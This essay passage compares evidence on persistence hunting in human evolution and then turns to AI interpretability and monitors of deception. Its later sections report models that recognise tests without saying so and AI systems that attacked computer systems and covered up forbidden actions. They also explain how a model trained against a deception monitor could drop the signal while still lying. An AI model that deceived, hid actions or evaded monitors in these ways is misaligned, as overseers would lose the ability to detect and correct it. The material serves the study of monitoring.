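|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence hunting | 2 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Bow and arrow | 41 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Club and spear | 11 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Probing burrows for small animals | 29 | 4 | 0.1 |

Persistence hunting comes out best, but its lead over the bow depends on two kudu and one wildebeest. If one of the kudu had escaped, persistence hunting would have brought in 2.5 kilograms a day, less than the bow. Hunting with dogs, on five other days, brought in 24.8 kilograms a day.

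The other eight hunts were for film crews, and only three succeeded. Liebenberg thinks that the crews pressed the men into hunts they would normally have declined. He therefore left out five of the ten hunts, four failures and one success, and calculated a success rate of 80 per cent from the rest. His reasons are plausible, but he chose the exclusions knowing how each hunt had ended. The crews also made hunting easier, because they used cars to search for fresh tracks and let the men refill their water bottles.

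The hunts are better evidence for persistence than for speed. The average speeds recorded for eight hunts ranged from 4.2 to 10 kilometres an hour, and only one exceeded about 7.4, roughly the speed at which people switch from walking to running. These averages include time spent searching for tracks, so the men did run part of the way. But one of them told Liebenberg that a hunter could walk some of the time and still run down a kudu.

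### Objections about tracking, weapons and walking

The anthropologists Pickering and Bunn challenged the hunting argument in 2007. They held that early *Homo* lacked the intelligence to track fleeing prey, and that recent hunter-gatherers rarely run to hunt or scavenge. They also cited a hunter who had walked after a duiker, a small antelope, for three hours until it overheated. Lieberman, Bramble and colleagues set out these objections and replied in *The evolution of endurance running and the tyranny of ethnography* (2007).

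On tracking, Lieberman and colleagues answered that many mammals with much smaller brains track their prey, and that early *Homo* could plan well enough to strike as many as 30 flakes from one stone. This makes some tracking ability likely. But carnivores rely heavily on smell, while the Kalahari hunters read footprints. Losing the trail was the main reason these hunters gave up. Liebenberg thinks early *Homo* might have followed tracks across soft, open sand, and that the skill needed to track in difficult terrain may be very recent.

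The argument about weapons is stronger. Early *Homo* had no bows or stone-tipped spears. Recent hunters throw spears from an average of only 7.8 metres, mostly at animals they have already trapped or disabled. Someone with a sharpened stick would have had to get even closer to an animal that could kick, which would have been much safer if the animal was already exhausted. Lieberman and colleagues infer that hominins who ate large animals must have had some method like this. But group hunting is another candidate. Chimpanzees and bonobos do it without weapons, and early humans could also have driven animals towards one another.

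Lieberman and colleagues respond to the duiker example by arguing that most mammals can pant while trotting but not while galloping. To overheat the prey, a hunter therefore has to keep it galloping, which a walker can seldom do. The slow average speeds in the Kalahari fit this argument only loosely, but a kudu gallops in bursts, and a faster hunter gives it less time to cool down between them.

### The energy sums

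Lieberman and colleagues then compared the energy a hunter uses with the energy in the meat. Their hunter weighs 65 kilograms and covers 14 kilometres, the distance a person walks in three hours at a comfortable pace. Walking takes 0.16 litres of oxygen per kilogram of body mass per kilometre, and each litre corresponds to 4.8 kilocalories:

0.16 × 65 × 14 × 4.8 ≈ 700 kcal

Running the same distance takes about 30 per cent more energy, or 910 kilocalories. The energy from the meat was calculated by assuming that 60 per cent of the carcass is edible and that this part provides 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram.

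| | 13 kg duiker | 200 kg ungulate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the meat | 15,600 kcal | 240,000 kcal |
| Walking 14 km, as a share of this | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Running 14 km, as a share of this | 5.8% | 0.4% |

Running after the duiker instead of walking reduces the hunter's net energy gain by only 210 kilocalories. The case for running therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that a runner can exhaust large animals and a walker usually can't. If so, the runner doesn't need to succeed often, because catching one large animal in 15 attempts would yield slightly more per attempt than catching a duiker every time.

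Most of the other assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the result. The longest Kalahari hunts covered 35 kilometres, which would take about 2,300 kilocalories by the same formula. That is still only 1 per cent of the energy in the large animal. *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement* (Brill and Dyble, 2025) gives a far higher figure of 51 megajoules per hunter, or about 12,200 kilocalories, over roughly two days. Three hunters who each used that much would together use 15 per cent of the energy they brought home. But they couldn't do it often, because 25.5 megajoules a day is about two to three times what men of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, normally use.

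These sums weaken part of the anatomical argument. If the energy used in running hardly affects the net energy gained from a hunt, a trait that saves a little of that energy hardly affects it either. The spring in the arch of the foot saves about 6 per cent, or 55 of the 910 kilocalories. Selection is unlikely to have favoured it for that saving alone in people who ate 200-kilogram animals. But a runner who uses less energy per kilometre can also run faster on the same amount of oxygen, or go further before tiring. If this raised the chance of a kill by just one percentage point, it would add an average of 2,400 kilocalories per hunt, more than 40 times the energy saved. The experiments on feet measured energy and muscle activity, so the arch's more important effect, on the chance of a kill, remains unknown.

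### A model of hunting returns

Morin and Winterhalder (2024), in *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running*, argue that time matters more than energy. They calculate the return per hour as

*R* = (*E* − *ct*)/*t*

where *E* is the energy in the meat, *c* is the energy the hunter uses per hour and *t* is the length of the pursuit in hours. Their example is a gemsbok, a large antelope with about 160,400 kilocalories of meat. They assume that three pursuits in four succeed, so the hours per animal caught are a third longer than a single pursuit.

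| Pursuit | Hours per animal caught | Return (kcal per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk 8 km at 4 km/h | 2.67 | 59,930 |
| Run 4 km at 10 km/h | 0.53 | 300,128 |
| Run 16 km at 10 km/h | 2.13 | 74,515 |

Running gives a better return than walking even if it makes the animal flee twice as far. It can also succeed less often and still be the better choice. If *t* is the average length of a pursuit and *p* its chance of success, running is better for all but small prey when

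*t*(walking)/*t*(running) > *p*(walking)/*p*(running)

So a runner who succeeds half as often as a walker still does better if the walker takes more than twice as long.

The model answers the objection that running uses too much energy. It can't show how far a runner would have to chase a gemsbok, or how often the chase would succeed, because both numbers are assumptions in the model. The measured hunts in the Kalahari covered 17 to 35 kilometres, compared with the four kilometres used in the model.

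The model also leaves out recovery. A 40-kilometre pursuit takes ten hours at a walk and four at a run, which gives the runner a 2.5-fold advantage. Lieberman and colleagues accept that either hunter would need to rest the next day. If each loses ten hours of other work to that rest, the totals are 20 hours for the walker and 14 for the runner, and the advantage falls to 1.4-fold.

### Five centuries of accounts

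Morin and Winterhalder searched more than 8,000 texts, including travel books, missionaries' accounts and government reports, for hunts in which people wore down their prey. They found 391 descriptions from 272 locations. In one from Hawaii in 1882, a hunter jogs after wild goats, which alternately bolt and rest until, after a couple of hours, they are too tired to flee.

Morin and Winterhalder could estimate hourly returns for 71 of the cases, and these largely overlapped with the returns from stalking and communal drives. The estimates are rough because few writers gave numbers, so Morin and Winterhalder converted phrases into hours and assumed a success rate of 75 or 50 per cent. The true success rate could be lower, since travellers were probably more likely to record a remarkable success than a failed hunt. A few very large values also dominate some averages. Four accounts of caribou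 hunts average about 111,000 kilocalories an hour, with a standard deviation of 153,000. The average for deer, which have the most estimates, is 4,374 kilocalories an hour.

The biological anthropologist Cara Wall-Scheffler, who had measured runners' most efficient speeds with Steudel-Numbers, saw the 391 cases as proof that persistence hunting was rare. Ancient Origins' *New Study Suggests Humans Developed Endurance by Running After Prey* quotes her comment to Science that "Selection acting every single day, everywhere, is more powerful". Pattison (2024) reported the dispute for Science in *Born to run?*. The palaeoanthropologist Scott Simpson allowed that persistence hunting may have been "part of the mix" but doubted that it was a big part, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Long-Distance Running May Have Evolved to Help Humans Chase Prey to Exhaustion*.

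A text that never mentions a chase, such as a missionary's memoir, is poor evidence that nobody chased game, so five descriptions per hundred texts may understate how common the practice was. Morin and Winterhalder get a better denominator from surveys in the 1930s and 1940s, when University of California anthropologists asked elders in western North America which of a long list of customs their parents and grandparents had practised. Of the 141 societies with an answer about running down game, 114 (81 per cent) had done it. Other texts from the same region mention it for only 44 societies, so ordinary accounts seem to miss most cases.

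Evidence that a society practised persistence hunting does not establish how often it did so. Of the 110 accounts that indicate frequency, 71 per cent describe the practice as common, usually in a particular season or in conditions such as crusted snow. Eighty of the 110 come from North America and only 18 from Africa, and ten of the African accounts call it common.

### How often a useful ability has to matter

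Wall-Scheffler is right that frequency matters, but selection also depends on the size of the benefit each time. Suppose a hunter attempts ten persistence hunts a year and better endurance raises his chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent. He then catches, on average, one extra gemsbok a year, which provides about 160,000 kilocalories. Suppose a different trait saves him 5 per cent of the energy he uses to walk 10 kilometres a day. Using Morin and Winterhalder's figure of 58.5 kilocalories per kilometre walked, he saves about 10,700 kilocalories a year. The extra gemsbok therefore provides about 15 times as much energy as he saves by walking more efficiently.

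Sharing can reverse this. If the hunter divides the gemsbok equally among 25 people, his portion is 6,400 kilocalories, and the saving in walking is worth more to him. The answer then depends on whether the other 24 are his relatives and what he gets in return.

Brill and Dyble offer some evidence that running ability was useful, drawn from more than 900 texts on hunter-gatherers, mainly from a worldwide sample of 57 societies. The Yukaghir of Siberia chose their chief hunter for his running, and among the Saulteaux of North America running ability affected status and marriage. People also ran to escape enemies. Good runners could therefore have left more children even where persistence hunting was rare.

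These other benefits support the general claim that selection favoured running, but they make it harder to show that hunting was the reason. War and status are at least possible explanations, although Lieberman told Science that hunting was the only reason anyone had proposed for humans' ability to run far. A lack of rival explanations would not be strong evidence for hunting anyway.

### From recent hunters to early *Homo*

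Lieberman and colleagues call heavy reliance on recent peoples "the tyranny of ethnography". Hunters with bows, horses, dogs or rifles have less reason to run, so the rarity of persistence hunting today is little evidence of how important it was two million years ago. Successful recent hunts are likewise weaker evidence that the method worked for early *Homo*, because the hunters had modern bodies and equipment that early *Homo* probably lacked. Hunters took advantage of snow in 31 per cent of Morin and Winterhalder's descriptions, often on snowshoes or skis. Liebenberg considers water containers a prerequisite for persistence hunting.

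Lieberman and colleagues also use the Kalahari hunts selectively. They combine a success rate of about 50 per cent with a meat yield 70 per cent higher than for bow and arrow. The success rate covers all ten hunts, but the higher yield comes only from the two hunts on foot, both successful. When Liebenberg used a success rate of 80 per cent, he reduced the yield in proportion. The same adjustment for 50 per cent gives 2.5 kilograms a day, slightly less than for the bow.

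Bones from early human sites could provide more direct evidence. Some researchers expect that if early humans ran down their prey, these bones would come mainly from very young and very old animals, which tire soonest. Morin and Winterhalder doubt this, because hunters in the accounts they studied caught animals of many ages. They may well be right, but without the prediction about age there is one fewer way to show that the hypothesis is false.

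Persistence hunting was also probably not the original benefit of endurance running. Liebenberg argues that early *Homo* could not have started hunting this way without already being able to run far, and he suggests that people first ran to reach carcasses before other scavengers did. On this account, persistence hunting began as an exaptation, a new use for an ability that had evolved for scavenging.

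Pickering and Bunn assumed that hominins did not scavenge in open country, because carcasses in the Serengeti last longer in the woods along rivers, where there are fewer hyenas. Lieberman and colleagues reply that hyenas do not run far in the heat of the day. A hominin who could do so might have seen vultures circling many kilometres away and reached the carcass first. Hadza foragers hurry to carcasses, "often at a run", but they often use weapons to drive off lions or hyenas, and early *Homo* had no comparable weapons.

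How much running to a carcass helps depends on how quickly other animals eat it. If vultures are circling 10 kilometres away, someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour arrives in two hours, and someone running at 10 arrives in one. Running helps only if another animal would have finished the carcass during the second hour. If the heat keeps hyenas away until evening, the walker may also arrive in time, unless vultures or other hominins eat the meat first.

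### Judging features by practical tasks

Liebenberg compared persistence hunting with hunting by bow and club because a way of hunting is worth using only if it beats the alternatives. Interpretability researchers have started to judge their methods in the same way. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving particular safety problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommended proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for problems that matter.

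A proxy task needs a baseline, because a feature that finds 90 per cent of harmful messages is less impressive if a list of keywords finds 92 per cent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared single neurons in open models with other methods. They chose neurons both by what activates them and by what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

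A neuron's label can be right even if a trained classifier outperforms the neuron. Suppose a model spreads information about harm over nine neurons, each of which is more active on harmful text by one standard deviation, with independent noise. In a balanced test, the best threshold on one neuron is right 69 per cent of the time. A classifier that adds up all nine is right 93 per cent of the time, because the signal grows ninefold and the noise only threefold. The model may still use the single neuron exactly as its label says.

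A method can also score well without working the way its developers think it does. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test the model for that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding it does lower the score and may be enough to stop a casual user, but it would be much less reassuring if someone with the model's weights could bring the knowledge back.

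### Turning internal activity into text

Some newer tools dispense with short labels and describe a model's internal activity in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to turn the internal activity **x** into text and the other to turn that text back into activity **x̂**:

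**x** → text → **x̂**

Training rewards the pair for making **x̂** close to **x**, but it does not directly reward true or even readable text. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions still became more informative during training. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the model had enough context to infer it.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with independent methods. In another test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and those with the tool did better than the baselines.

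The tool's training can allow false statements in its descriptions. Suppose a description reads "the user is a nurse, and the model suspects a test". If the first half is enough to reproduce nearly all of **x**, training does little to make the second half accurate. A researcher can delete the claim about the test and see whether **x̂** matches **x** less closely. If it does, the claim probably carries information about the activity, although the model might not use that information.

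Anthropic also wants interpretability to help catch misbehaviour as it happens. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss more. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Another reason for the shift is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

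### Useful monitors with wrong labels

People can act successfully on a wrong explanation. Liebenberg mentions a belief recorded in the Kalahari that a chased antelope slows down because it cannot chew its cud and gets indigestion. If the real cause is overheating, a hunter who holds this belief will still catch antelopes on hot days, because the chase interrupts their chewing and heats them up. He is more likely to fail on a cold day, when the chase still stops them chewing but heats them less.

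Similarly, a monitor needs a signal that correlates with the behaviour in the conversations it watches, whether or not the signal causes that behaviour. The "deception" feature that actually promotes sales talk could therefore help a company monitor a sales assistant, if the assistant's false claims usually come with a sales pitch. The table gives invented results for a million conversations, 1,000 of them deceptive.

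| Situation | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Legal assistant | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| Sales assistant after training to avoid alarms | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

Even in the first row, more than nine alarms in ten are false, because deception is rare. The monitor is still useful, since reviewers can find 90 per cent of the deceptive conversations by reading about 1 per cent of the total.

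The legal assistant deceives people just as often but without the sales talk, and the monitor misses 95 per cent of the cases. It raises far fewer alarms, so a company that trusted the label would probably conclude that the legal assistant was more honest. Testing the monitor again on known deception in legal conversations would reveal the mistake. Karne's tests on Serbian sentences suggest that even a change of language can require new testing.

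In the last row, the company has trained the sales assistant to set off fewer alarms. The assistant could do this by lying less, or by dropping the sales talk while still lying. Undetected lying is more likely if the label is wrong, because the model can then remove the signal without changing the behaviour. It is still possible with a correct label, since training could move the model's representation of deception to a direction that the monitor does not read.

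The monitor's misses matter less if another safeguard catches them. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning misses 20 per cent of deceptive conversations and a monitor of its internal activity misses 50 per cent. If their failures are independent, the two together miss only 10 per cent. If the monitor catches only cases that the written reasoning already reveals, they still miss 20 per cent. The number of deceptive conversations that only the monitor catches is therefore a better measure of its value than its overall miss rate.
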